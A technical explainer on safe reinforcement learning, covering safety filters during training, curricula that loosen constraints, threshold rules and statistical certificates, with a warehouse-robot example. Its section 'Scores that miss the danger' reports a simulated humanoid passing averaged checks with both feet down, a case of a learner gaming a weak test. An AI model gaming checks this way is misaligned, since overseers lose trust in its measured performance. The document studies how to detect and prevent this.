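A fall can take too few steps to show up in the intervention rate. When Daneshmand and colleagues ran the finished Ant policies alone, the robots spent about 0.024 per cent of their steps outside the region, or a quarter of a step per 1,000-step episode. At 0.12 falls per episode, that is roughly two steps per fall. If the warehouse robot were similar, 0.01 collisions per episode would mean an intervention rate of about 0.00002, which a developer would easily round to zero.

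The rate also depends on where the boundary is. In the HalfCheetah runs that kept the radius at its maximum, the recovery policy did not intervene on any of the ten seeds, although the robot fell thousands of times. The region was so large that the robot could fall without leaving it. Similarly, when the formula for distance from the upright pose was badly scaled on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, 61 per cent of the falls came in episodes where the recovery policy never took over.

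Loosening a constraint enlarges the permitted region, which tends to lower the intervention rate even if the policy hasn't improved. If a developer loosens the constraint whenever the rate falls, each step could lower the rate again and seem to justify the next.

A low intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that a learner is safe unaided. A high rate is a more useful warning, though it can also mean that the region is too cautious. Disengagement rates for automated vehicles are ambiguous in the same way. Among the three robots in the table, Go1 had the highest intervention rate, the largest loss of return and the most falls. In the most successful Walker2d configuration, the recovery policy controlled 27 per cent of steps late in training and cut falls from about 38,000 to 9,600. When the recovery policy was disabled, the reward fell from 636 to 260, while robots trained without one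 earned 861.

### Reducing dependence

An intervention penalty restores some of the missing signal, and a penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores more. With a weight w, the learner receives

r − w·(proposed action − executed action)²

in place of the reward r. Near the shelf, a proposal of 0.6 metres a second now costs 0.01w and a proposal of 2 costs 2.25w, so the learner has a reason to slow down.

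The weight has to be large enough. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight, a task with a maximum return of 250, and then removed its safety filter.

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

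With the filter on, weights from 0.1 to 10 gave returns within 2 per cent of each other. The best weight, 1, lost 85 per cent of its return without the filter, and a developer could not have guessed this from the results with the filter on.

Even the drones whose return did not fall broke the constraints once the filter was removed. The return measured only how closely the drone followed its path, and the permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the path. A test without the filter therefore has to count violations directly. A penalty also teaches the learner to avoid whatever the filter forbids, including safe actions if the filter is too strict. This could work against a developer who plans to loosen the constraint later.

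Imitation gives the learner a correct action to copy. In the final tests on Ant without recovery, SafeExplorer earned 3,124 with 90 falls, while the same method without imitation earned 433 with 688 falls. Leaving out failed recoveries also matters on Ant, where the recovery policy completed only 70 to 91 per cent of its attempts in a separate check. A variant that weighted recoveries by their estimated benefit, and so still used the failed ones, earned 877 with 437 falls.

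A learner can imitate only what its teacher has demonstrated, and SafeExplorer's recovery policy demonstrates only in states that the robot reaches. Gadipudi and colleagues fill this gap with artificial states, in which simulated robots are close to, and moving towards, each other or an obstacle. They calculate what the filter would do in each state and train the policy to copy that action, so no robot has to carry out the dangerous manoeuvre.

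Policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter when each robot sensed only its surroundings. An earlier method that relied on changing the reward collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes under the same conditions. The new method was less reliable when each robot received the whole scene as input, with collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting.

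Gadipudi's group also prove an upper bound on the probability of a collision, which depends on the error in copying the filter, for robots that can change velocity instantly. The proof assumes that the artificial states cover the situations the robots will meet: for some fixed number C, no kind of situation is more than C times as common in use as in the artificial data. The developer must therefore argue that the imagined near-collisions cover the real ones, and a warehouse may contain hazards that nobody imagined.

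Tests without the shield measure how the learner behaves unprotected, which is what matters, but they can cause the harm that the shield was there to prevent. On Ant, five test episodes after every fourth update come to about 1,220 unprotected episodes over a run of 976 updates. At the final rate of 0.12 falls per episode, these would add about 146 falls to the 423 that happened in training, and more if the robot fell more often earlier on. The extra falls do no damage in a simulator. On a physical robot, a developer would want to run fewer tests, only when the results could change a decision, and perhaps pad the floor.

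### Keeping the shield for good

A learner's dependence on its shield does no harm while the shield is on and working, so a developer could leave it on permanently. A 2025 theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports this choice. The theorem counts an action as safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest set of states within which a controller can stay safe forever. It requires the filter φ to replace every unsafe action with a safe one and leave every safe action unchanged.

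Write Q(s, a) for the best return available after action a in state s. Under such a filter,

max over all actions a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of Q(s, a)

The two sides are equal because the filter turns the full list of actions into exactly the list of safe ones. A learner that ignores the filter and looks for the best result is therefore solving the same problem as one that considers only safe actions. Action aliasing is harmless here because the robot will travel at 0.5 metres a second whether it proposes 2 or 0.5.

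The theorem also requires that training start from safe states, that rewards be bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter not change over time. The learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems of this kind, and the same filter must remain in place at deployment. Even then, the theorem does not show how long learning will take.

Loosening a shield during training violates the theorem's requirement that the shield stay the same. The theorem can apply only after the last change, and only if the final shield blocks no safe actions.

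Perfect filters are also hard to build. Exact methods work for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, but the simulated cars in the paper's experiments had 40 or more. A filter based on a neural network's estimate of safety reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Another filter, which simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action, had no violations on any of five seeds. It relied on a car being safe once it stops, which isn't true of a walking robot that stops in mid-stride.

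If the filter will stay on after training, it makes sense to train with it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drones without a filter or any penalty, and the drones' average return fell from 222 to 200 when a filter was added afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

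Practical limits can still force a developer to remove a filter. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use in training requires the position and proposed action of every robot in the team. For 20 robots, each filter calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time between control decisions, while the learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

A permanent shield changes what the developer has to prove. If the warehouse robot would cause a collision in one of every five episodes without a shield, a shield that stops 95 per cent of them lowers the rate to the tolerance of 0.01. The developer could raise the speed cap on the first day of training if they had good evidence for the 95 per cent. That evidence would have to come from runs at the higher speed, because a robot that moves twice as fast needs about four times the distance to brake.

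## Performance thresholds: loosening when the learner does well enough

A developer can wait to loosen a constraint until the learner's results justify it. A performance-threshold rule has four parts. The score is what the developer measures, such as the share of episodes with a collision, and the window is the number of episodes averaged. The threshold is the value that counts as a pass, and the step is how far the constraint loosens after a pass. For the warehouse robot, the developer might count collisions over 100 test episodes and raise the speed cap by one step if there was at most one collision.

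This rule doesn't require predicting how long learning will take. A robot that learns slowly gets the higher speed later than one that learns quickly, and a robot that learns nothing can get it only by luck.

### From curriculum learning to a robot hand

Threshold rules come from curriculum learning, in which a learner practises easier tasks before harder ones. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) surveys later versions. All of them need a way to tell when a learner has mastered a task. For an image classifier, an accuracy close to 100 per cent is enough. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning has no such standard, because the highest possible return may be unknown or differ between versions of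 a task. A collision rate avoids this problem because its best value is always zero.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI, contains an early threshold rule with all four parts. The policy trained entirely in simulation and had to work on a real hand, so the researchers varied the simulator's physics to prepare it for surprises. Each property, such as friction or gravity, had a range of values that started as a single point. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, widened the ranges as follows:

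1. Pick one property and fix it at one end of its range. Draw the other properties at random from theirs.
2. Run the policy and store its score (the number of successes in the episode) in a buffer for that end of the range.
3. When the buffer holds m scores, average them and empty the buffer.
4. If the average is at or above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a step Δ. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move it back by Δ. Otherwise leave it alone.

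The test takes place at the edge of the range, where the policy is most likely to fail. Similarly, the warehouse developer should test the robot at the full speed being considered. The gap between the two thresholds stops the range from moving back and forth with every small change in the score. OpenAI's rule controlled the difficulty of a simulated task, so raising the difficulty too early did no damage. The learner lost 20 points of reward for dropping the cube.

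*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) compares switching between training phases based on performance with switching at fixed times. On three simulated control tasks, the performance-based switch did as well as or better than a switch after a half, a third or an eighth of the run. On one difficult task it came late or never, and the runs that never switched were those in which the agent had failed to learn. A developer would likewise want a safety constraint to stay in place when the agent has not learned.

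However, a demanding threshold can stall training. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025) trains a drone to fly through increasingly curved tubes. It keeps the required success rates moderate because anything above 90 per cent risked leaving the drone stuck at an intermediate level. By comparison, the warehouse tolerance of 0.01 requires 99 per cent of episodes to be free of collisions.

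### CurlTraC: a budget set by recent results

CurlTraC, the method of Tzannetos and colleagues, starts with a generous cost budget and shrinks it towards the budget that will apply at deployment. Although this tightens the constraint instead of loosening it, the method is worth examining because its rule is explicit and its inventors compared it with a fixed schedule.

An attempt at a task earns its reward only if its total cost stays within the budget α. For a language model, the cost is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Write V(α) for the current policy's average reward on a task under budget α, α* for the deployment budget, and α_max for a budget so large that it has no effect. At each update, CurlTraC chooses

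the α closest to α* for which V(α) ≥ min(β, V(α_max))

The threshold β is 0.5 in all the main experiments. The minimum handles tasks where the learner cannot reach 0.5 even with an unlimited budget.

A larger budget never lowers the average reward, so the program can find α by binary search. It tries a budget halfway along the possible range, moves to the lower half if the average reward reaches the threshold and to the upper half if not, and repeats. The search needs no new attempts, because a stored answer of 90 tokens meets any budget of 90 or more. Suppose eight of a model's last ten answers to a problem were right, with lengths of 40, 55, 60, 80, 90, 120, 150 and 200 tokens. The smallest budget that rewards five of the ten is 90. At that budget, half of the model's recent answers would earn nothing, which gives it an incentive to write shorter ones. The researchers also stored ten attempts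 per task, except in one set-up, where they stored 15.

Their theorem shows why a gradual approach can save training time. A learner makes H choices between left and right, and only the path that goes left every time fits the final budget. A random learner finds that path with probability (1/2)^H, so under the final budget it needs 2^H attempts on average to earn its first reward. The curriculum instead begins with a budget that accepts the whole left half of the tree. Half of the attempts succeed, and they teach the learner to start by going left. The budget then shrinks to the left quarter, which teaches the second choice, and so on. Stage t requires

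K_t = ln(2/q) / (2w²(1 − w)^(t−1))

attempts, where w is the chance of a wrong turn that remains at each choice and q is the chance that the stage fails. Tzannetos and colleagues set w = 2/(H + 1). Then 1/w² grows like H² and the other factors stay bounded, so the H stages together take on the order of H³ attempts. With q = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,750 attempts for 12 choices, compared with 4,096 under the final budget. For 20 choices it gives about 12,400, compared with over a million. (Keeping the chance of failure over all the stages at 0.05 would take somewhat more.) The theorem also lets β fall from stage to stage, to about 0.07 by the last of 20, whereas the experiments hold it at 0.5.

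The fixed schedule in the comparison shrank the budget exponentially. It trained agents effectively on small navigation tasks that all had the same final budget, but its results were uneven on school mathematics problems, where each problem had its own budget of 10 to 35 per cent of the original answer's length. The table gives the share of test problems from the SVAMP and GSM8K problem sets that the language models Qwen and MetaMath answered correctly and within budget at the end of training.

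| Problems and model | CurlTraC | CurlTraC with one shared budget | Exponential schedule | Final budget throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SVAMP, MetaMath | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, MetaMath | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

CurlTraC's separate budget for each problem explains only part of its lead. The version with one shared budget also beat the schedule in all four rows, so responding to the learner's results seems to help by itself, though each figure averages only three runs. The schedule also had an advantage in this comparison. Tzannetos and colleagues estimated its length from the time CurlTraC took to converge, which a developer without an adaptive run couldn't do, and they reported the most competitive of the four lengths they tried.

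Following the learner's own pace should also help when loosening a constraint. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns a learner that earns no reward under a strict limit, and a loosening rule starts with the strict limit on purpose. Old attempts can't be reused in the same way either. A stored answer shows exactly what would have happened under another token budget, because the budget changes only how the answer is scored. But a speed cap changes what the robot does, so a safe trip at 1 metre a second doesn't show whether the robot would have crashed at 2.

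A premature step also does more harm when it loosens a safety constraint. With ten attempts, a measured success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. That much noise is tolerable in CurlTraC because a premature step wastes some computing time and the next update can reverse it.

### A teacher that chooses the safeguard

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, apply thresholds to a real safety constraint. A teacher program supervises a student program and has a fixed set of interventions to choose from. Each intervention consists of a set of trigger states and a way of returning the student to safety when it enters one. The teacher moves on to the next intervention when

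average return ≥ ω₁ and rescue rate ≤ ω₂

Both scores come from a test under the current intervention. The rescue rate is the average number of times per episode that the student enters a trigger state.

An optimizer tunes the thresholds ω₁ and ω₂ over a series of students. It trains one student under a curriculum, records the student's final performance, adjusts the thresholds and the order of the interventions, and repeats the process with a new student. Tuning took 30 students on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with dangerous tiles, and 140 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that it cannot sense.

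The Lunar Lander curriculum starts with a narrow intervention, which confines the spacecraft to a steep funnel above the pad, and later loosens the constraint by switching to a wide one, which lets it fly in much more of the sky.

| Intervention during training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures in training, per student |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow throughout | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| Wide throughout | 79.2% | 3.5 |
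| Narrow, then wide | 89.2% | 1.7 |
| None | 88.5% | 1,251 |

On Frozen Lake, the tuned curriculum led to a 96 per cent success rate and no failures in training, compared with 77 per cent and about 3,076 failures without a teacher.

The interventions, not the thresholds, kept these students safe. Turchetta and colleagues prove that an intervention prevents every violation in training if its trigger states include all the unsafe states and the student cannot reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state. If every intervention in the set meets this condition, the teacher can switch at any moment without causing a violation, and badly chosen thresholds can only slow training or lower final performance. Their Lunar Lander interventions did not quite meet the condition, which explains the few failures.

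A second result concerns the student after the teacher has gone. For any fixed policy,

unaided failures per episode ≤ rescues per episode + failures per episode despite the teacher

Until the first rescue, the student behaves the same with or without the teacher. So an unaided failure can happen only in an episode where the teacher would have rescued the student, or where the student would have failed even with the teacher. If a student needs 0.006 rescues per episode and still fails 0.002 times per episode with the teacher, its unaided failure rate is at most 0.008. This bound is much better evidence than SafeExplorer's intervention rate, which counts steps rather than rescues.

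The bound holds for true averages, and estimates from a short test may be inaccurate. The optimizer also scored each curriculum by the students' final return rather than their failure rate. In one set of Lunar Lander runs, students from the tuned curriculum failed in 10.5 per cent of their unaided landings, compared with 7.9 per cent for students trained without a teacher.

The same curriculum worked for students with noisy position sensors. They failed 2.6 times in training, compared with 1,696 times without a teacher, and landed successfully almost as often (83 against 86 per cent). These students had more time to train, and the interventions account for most of the reduction in failures, but the result is encouraging for developers who have to tune a rule on one robot and use it on another. Curricula improve performance less dependably. In *CRAX*, a curriculum improved results on two tasks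 with walking robots but did no better than direct training on a navigation task.

### Rules that can take a step back

Sootla and colleagues built two controllers that adjust their cost budget in response to measured costs. The first starts from a preset series of reference budgets and corrects it. After each round of training, it computes the error e, which is the reference budget minus the measured cost, and changes the budget by

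K_p·e + K_i·(sum of recent errors)

up to a maximum step. K_p and K_i are constants that the developer chooses. The sum builds up when the learner keeps overspending by a little, which the first term would hardly correct. The second controller uses reinforcement learning itself to choose between lowering, keeping and raising the budget. It earns the most for lowering the budget when costs are well above it and for raising the budget when they are well below. In the experiments it also made a random choice 5 per cent of the time, so it could raise the budget whatever the costs had been.

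Both controllers were tested only on a simulated pendulum learning to swing upright. They reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but neither prevented an initial burst of violations. The first controller did better, helped by its preset series. Sootla and colleagues raised the budget on a fixed schedule, from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, on six harder tasks with simulated robots. The average cost over training was 22 to 30 per cent lower than with the same algorithm at the full budget. Those runs support starting with a strict limit, but they don't show whether costs are a better trigger than time.

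The pendulum experiments also varied how heavily the first controller smoothed its error, which has the same effect as changing the window. With heavy smoothing, the controller did not respond to isolated violations, and violations continued. Light smoothing made it respond to almost every violation but caused abrupt changes in the budget early on. Sootla and colleagues recommend starting with light smoothing.

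Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, compared adaptive and fixed timing more cleanly. They trained simulated walking robots while disturbing their movements, and they raised or lowered the probability of a disturbance as the robots' smoothed return rose or fell. They compared this with a linear schedule that had the same average disturbance. After 3 million steps, both groups of robots resisted the worst disturbances about equally well, but the adaptively trained robots walked better when undisturbed. On a scale where 100 is expert level, they scored 97.5 against the linear schedule's 76.5 on the one-legged Hopper, 93.0 against 88.7 on HalfCheetah and 130.8 against 123.7 on Ant. Timing can evidently matter even when total exposure is equal. However, the adaptive rule responds to return, and a good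 return does not imply low risk.

### Scores that miss the danger

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for a delivery, loses 1 for a collision and gets nothing if it runs out of time. One policy delivers in 95 per cent of episodes, times out in 4 per cent and collides in 1 per cent. Another delivers in 97 per cent and collides in 3 per cent. Both average 0.94 points, so no threshold on average reward can separate them, even though the second collides three times as often.

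Even a score that measures the right behaviour can fail if it averages over too much. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid being trained to stand on one leg. The training program increased the required leg movement whenever the average error in the joint angles was below 0.25 radians. The robot passed all seven checks with both feet on the floor because the error was averaged over every tracked joint and the whole movement. That average was only 0.06 or 0.07 radians, even though the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees).

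This test was weak because it averaged errors across joints and over time. If one of ten joints is off by an angle e for a fraction ρ of the movement, it adds only ρe/10 to the average. With ρ = 0.3 and no other errors, the test would accept a miss of up to 8 radians, more than a full turn. Requiring the robot not to fall did not help, because a robot that keeps both feet down rarely falls.

Collision rates have the same weakness. Suppose the warehouse robot collides on 15 per cent of trips through a narrow aisle and on 0.05 per cent of other trips. If 5 per cent of its trips go through the aisle, its overall collision rate is about 0.8 per cent, which is within the tolerance. If a change in stock later sends half of its trips through the aisle, the rate rises to about 7.5 per cent.

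Bora recommends scoring the largest error and testing the outcome directly, in this case by checking that the lifted foot carries almost no weight. He also suggests counting how often the rule prevents training from moving on. The humanoid's seven increases happened about as quickly as a built-in minimum wait allowed. If every policy passes the threshold, the schedule is in effect fixed, and the developer may not notice.

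### What a single check lets through

Now suppose the developer measures the right thing. The robot drives 100 test episodes at the higher speed with its shield off, while a person walks behind it with a stop button. Each stop that prevents a collision counts as a violation. The robot passes if it has at most 1 violation in the 100 episodes, so that its measured violation rate is no higher than the tolerance of 0.01.

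If the policy stays the same during the test and the episodes are independent, a policy with a true violation rate p passes with probability

(1 − p)^100 + 100·p·(1 − p)^99

The first term is the chance of no violations and the second is the chance of exactly one. For p = 0.03, three times the tolerance, they come to 0.0476 and 0.1471, so the policy passes about 19 per cent of the time. The next table gives the chance of passing for three windows. The last two windows allow the same measured rate of 0.01. The ten-episode window allows no violations, because even one would exceed that rate.

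| True violation rate | None in 10 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 10 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A window of ten is enough for CurlTraC, whose attempts succeed about half the time, but it is nearly useless for rare events. An untrained warehouse robot that collides in one episode out of five would still complete ten episodes without a collision 11 per cent of the time.

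The 100-episode check is much better than the schedule that the developer tuned on robot A. That schedule gave robot B the higher speed when its policy was so risky that it would have passed the check less than once in a thousand tries. The check is less reliable at stopping policies whose risk is only a few times the tolerance. Robot A's risk is 0.03 at about episode 1,900, and robot B's is 0.03 at about episode 7,600. If they passed the check then, A would have about 20 collisions at the higher speed before its risk fell to the tolerance, and B would have about 80.

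A policy with a rate of 0.03 has a 19 per cent chance of passing a single check, and a learner that fails can usually try again. The chance that a policy which has passed is this dangerous is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many dangerous policies take the test. The developer never chose the 19 per cent, which follows from the window and the threshold. With a certificate, the developer chooses an error probability first and derives the test from it.

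### After the pass

A learner that passes a test can later lose the skill if it stops practising it, because training continues to change its policy. Bora found that this can happen when training restarts between stages. His program saved the humanoid's policy but not its curriculum level, so a robot that had worked up to walking at 1.7 metres a second restarted at 1.0. The program did not raise the speed again for 2,000 rounds of training, and nothing in the training maintained the faster gait during that time. He recommends saving the curriculum level with the policy.

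A developer who uses ordinary training episodes as the test has a related problem, because the policy changes within the window. If robot A's score is its average collision rate over the last 1,000 episodes, the score is about 1.7 times the robot's current risk, since it includes episodes from older, clumsier versions of the policy. The score reaches 0.01 about 540 episodes after the risk does. This delay adds some caution while the robot improves, but it hides the decline if the robot gets worse.

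A lower threshold, like the one in OpenAI's rule, lets the developer tighten the constraint again, but only after harm has begun to show. Suppose the warehouse robot's collision risk climbs back to 0.05 per episode at the higher speed, and the developer lowers the speed cap after three collisions within 100 episodes. The robot will run at the higher speed for about 60 episodes on average before the developer lowers the cap.

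## Certifying one policy: how much evidence is enough

A developer who wants a more reliable test than the 100-episode check can fix the tolerance p0 and the error probability δ in advance, then calculate how long the test must be. The warehouse robot still drives at the higher speed with its shield off.

### A clean record

The simplest certificate requires n episodes without a single violation. If the episodes are independent, a policy with a true violation rate of p manages this with probability (1 − p)^n. Riskier policies have a smaller chance, so of all the policies at or above the tolerance, one exactly at p0 is the most likely to pass. Its chance is at most δ when

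(1 − p0)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p0))

With p0 = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the robot needs 299 clean episodes. The numerator, ln 20, is very close to 3, and the denominator is very close to p0 when p0 is small. A developer therefore needs about 3/p0 clean episodes for 95 per cent confidence, or about 4.6/p0 for 99 per cent.

The same formula, U = 1 − δ^(1/n), gives an upper bound on the probability of any event that has not occurred in n trials. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to judge their own answers, applies it to a model that fails a problem on every attempt. After 8 failures, the model's chance of solving the problem could still be as high as 31 per cent, and after 64 failures it could be as high as 4.6 per cent.

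In medicine, the approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in meeting regulatory requirements.

### The price of a strict test

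Good policies often fail this test, because a single unsafe episode out of 299 ends the attempt. A policy with half the tolerated risk has a 22 per cent chance of passing (0.995^299), and one with a tenth of the tolerated risk has a 74 per cent chance.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for a few violations. After k violations in n episodes, U is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have had a probability of exactly δ:

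Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i)·U^i·(1 − U)^(n−i) = δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. The formula reduces to the one for a clean record when k = 0, and it gives the bound of 0.019 for the robot with 3 collisions in 400 episodes. The next table shows the shortest test that certifies a rate below 0.01 at δ = 0.05 for each permitted number of violations.

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.005 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.001 |
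|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose they plan for 299 episodes, see one collision and extend the test to 473. A policy exactly at the tolerance then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

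Requiring a certificate delays the higher speed even for a robot whose risk is already within the tolerance. Robot A reaches the tolerance at about episode 2,996, but if it took the 299-episode test then, it would almost certainly fail. The developer can either train the robot for longer or test it for longer. If A trains until its risk is 0.001 and then takes the short test, it stays at the lower speed for about 2,600 extra episodes and has a 74 per cent chance of passing. If it trains only until its risk is 0.005 and then takes the 1,693-episode test, it stays there for about 2,390 extra episodes and has a 77 per cent chance.

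For the slow learner, B, the same two plans take about 9,500 episodes with the short test and 4,470 with the longer one, so the longer test shortens B's delay by more than half. However, about 8 violations are expected during the longer test, compared with 0.3 during the short one.

### Harm that comes in degrees

A scraped shelf is less serious than an injured worker, and a count of violations treats them alike. The developer could instead score each episode from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the worst damage possible) and bound the average cost. If n independent episodes have a measured average of m, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

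U = m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This formula uses only the range of the scores, so it has to allow for the largest variance that the range permits. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the variance V measured in the sample:

U = m + √(2V·ln(2/δ) / n) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

If the scores barely vary, the middle term almost vanishes and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's 1/√n. Suppose 2,000 episodes have an average cost of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.0075 and Hoeffding's is about 0.029, so only the first would certify an average cost below 0.01.

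The last term makes the empirical Bernstein bound weak in small samples. In *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions*, Bax and Ouimet (2021) compared it with Hoeffding's bound on scores with ten equally common, evenly spaced values, and Hoeffding's was tighter up to about 600 observations. They also constructed a bound for scores with few possible values by applying a binomial bound to the chance of scoring at or below each value. This bound was the tightest of all up to 1,000 observations.

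Both general bounds require more episodes than Clopper–Pearson when the data are a plain count of violations. To certify a violation rate of at most 0.01 with no observed violations, Clopper–Pearson requires 299 episodes, the empirical Bernstein bound 862, and Hoeffding's 14,979. Converting a graded measure into a yes-or-no one can therefore reduce the number of episodes needed. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing verified controllers, counts a scenario as a failure if the policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a declared minimum reward, so a single certificate covers both safety and reward.

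Student's t-test gives tighter bounds on an average by assuming that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. This assumption is dangerous for rare events. After 20 episodes without a collision, the sample variance is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the robot would pass at any tolerance. Yet a policy that collides in 5 per cent of episodes has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 episodes without a collision.

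### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

A developer usually picks the policy to test from many candidates. If the same episodes serve for both the choice and the test, the winner may simply be the luckiest. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that testing just two policies on the same data, and accepting either if it passes, can double the error probability to 2δ. Their solution has four steps:

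1. Split the data into two parts. They put one fifth in the first part and four fifths in the second.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to compute a bound on the candidate's performance that is wrong with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound meets the requirement, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

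A bad policy can pass the test only if the bound in step 3 is wrong, so the guarantee holds however poor the search in step 2 was. A poor search only makes "No Solution Found" more common. To make that outcome less common, the search picks the policy with the best predicted return among those predicted to pass.

The method can test a policy without running it, using episodes recorded under an older policy. Each episode is weighted by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This works only if the older policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take, which rules out records made under a lower speed cap. The weights can be very large, so Thomas and colleagues tried three bounds: a cautious one related to the empirical Bernstein bound, a t-test, and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The last two are approximate,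 so their true error rate can exceed δ.

On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak engine must get a car out of a valley, the method needed 900 episodes to approve a better policy with the cautious bound. Cross-validation, used to prevent overfitting in the search, reduced this to 400. At δ = 0.05, the method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of trials on Mountain Car, and never on a small grid world or a digital marketing task. The bounds were much stricter than necessary, so the method needed extra data. The guarantee also covers only one use of the procedure. Over k uses the error can reach kδ, which Thomas (2017) gives in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* as a correction to an earlier figure of 2δ.

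Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalized the idea and named such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of bad behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. An algorithm a that receives data D must then satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

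For the warehouse robot, g would be the collision rate minus p0. The requirement applies to the algorithm, which must rarely return a bad policy, whatever data it happens to receive.

The main test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the algorithm had to avoid proposing policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed such policies, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better policies with three to six months of data.

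A result of "No Solution Found" rejects the whole candidate policy, including whatever it did well. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the existing policy in cases where good candidate policies disagree and the new policy elsewhere, then tests the combination. In simulations at δ = 0.05, this method kept its error rate within 5 per cent. With 1,000 or more data points, it also found certified improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 method. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that never falls back on the existing policy did better. The warehouse developer could similarly keep the old speed cap in the narrow aisle and seek a certificate only for the rest of the floor.

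### HC-RLHF: a certificate for a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, trains two such models, a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is.

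The algorithm splits the prompts into a training part and a safety part. On the training part, it looks for the most helpful language model that satisfies

average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the highest acceptable average cost. K depends on δ and on the sizes of the training batches and the safety part, and the researchers deliberately inflate it. The candidate must therefore beat the limit by a margin in training, which makes it more likely to pass later. A t-test on the safety part then gives an upper bound on the average cost, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" if the bound is above τ.

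With δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never returned an unsafe model. By the zero-failure formula, 30 clean runs put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the 10 per cent limit set by δ. This bound overstates the evidence, because the runs resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the runs don't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

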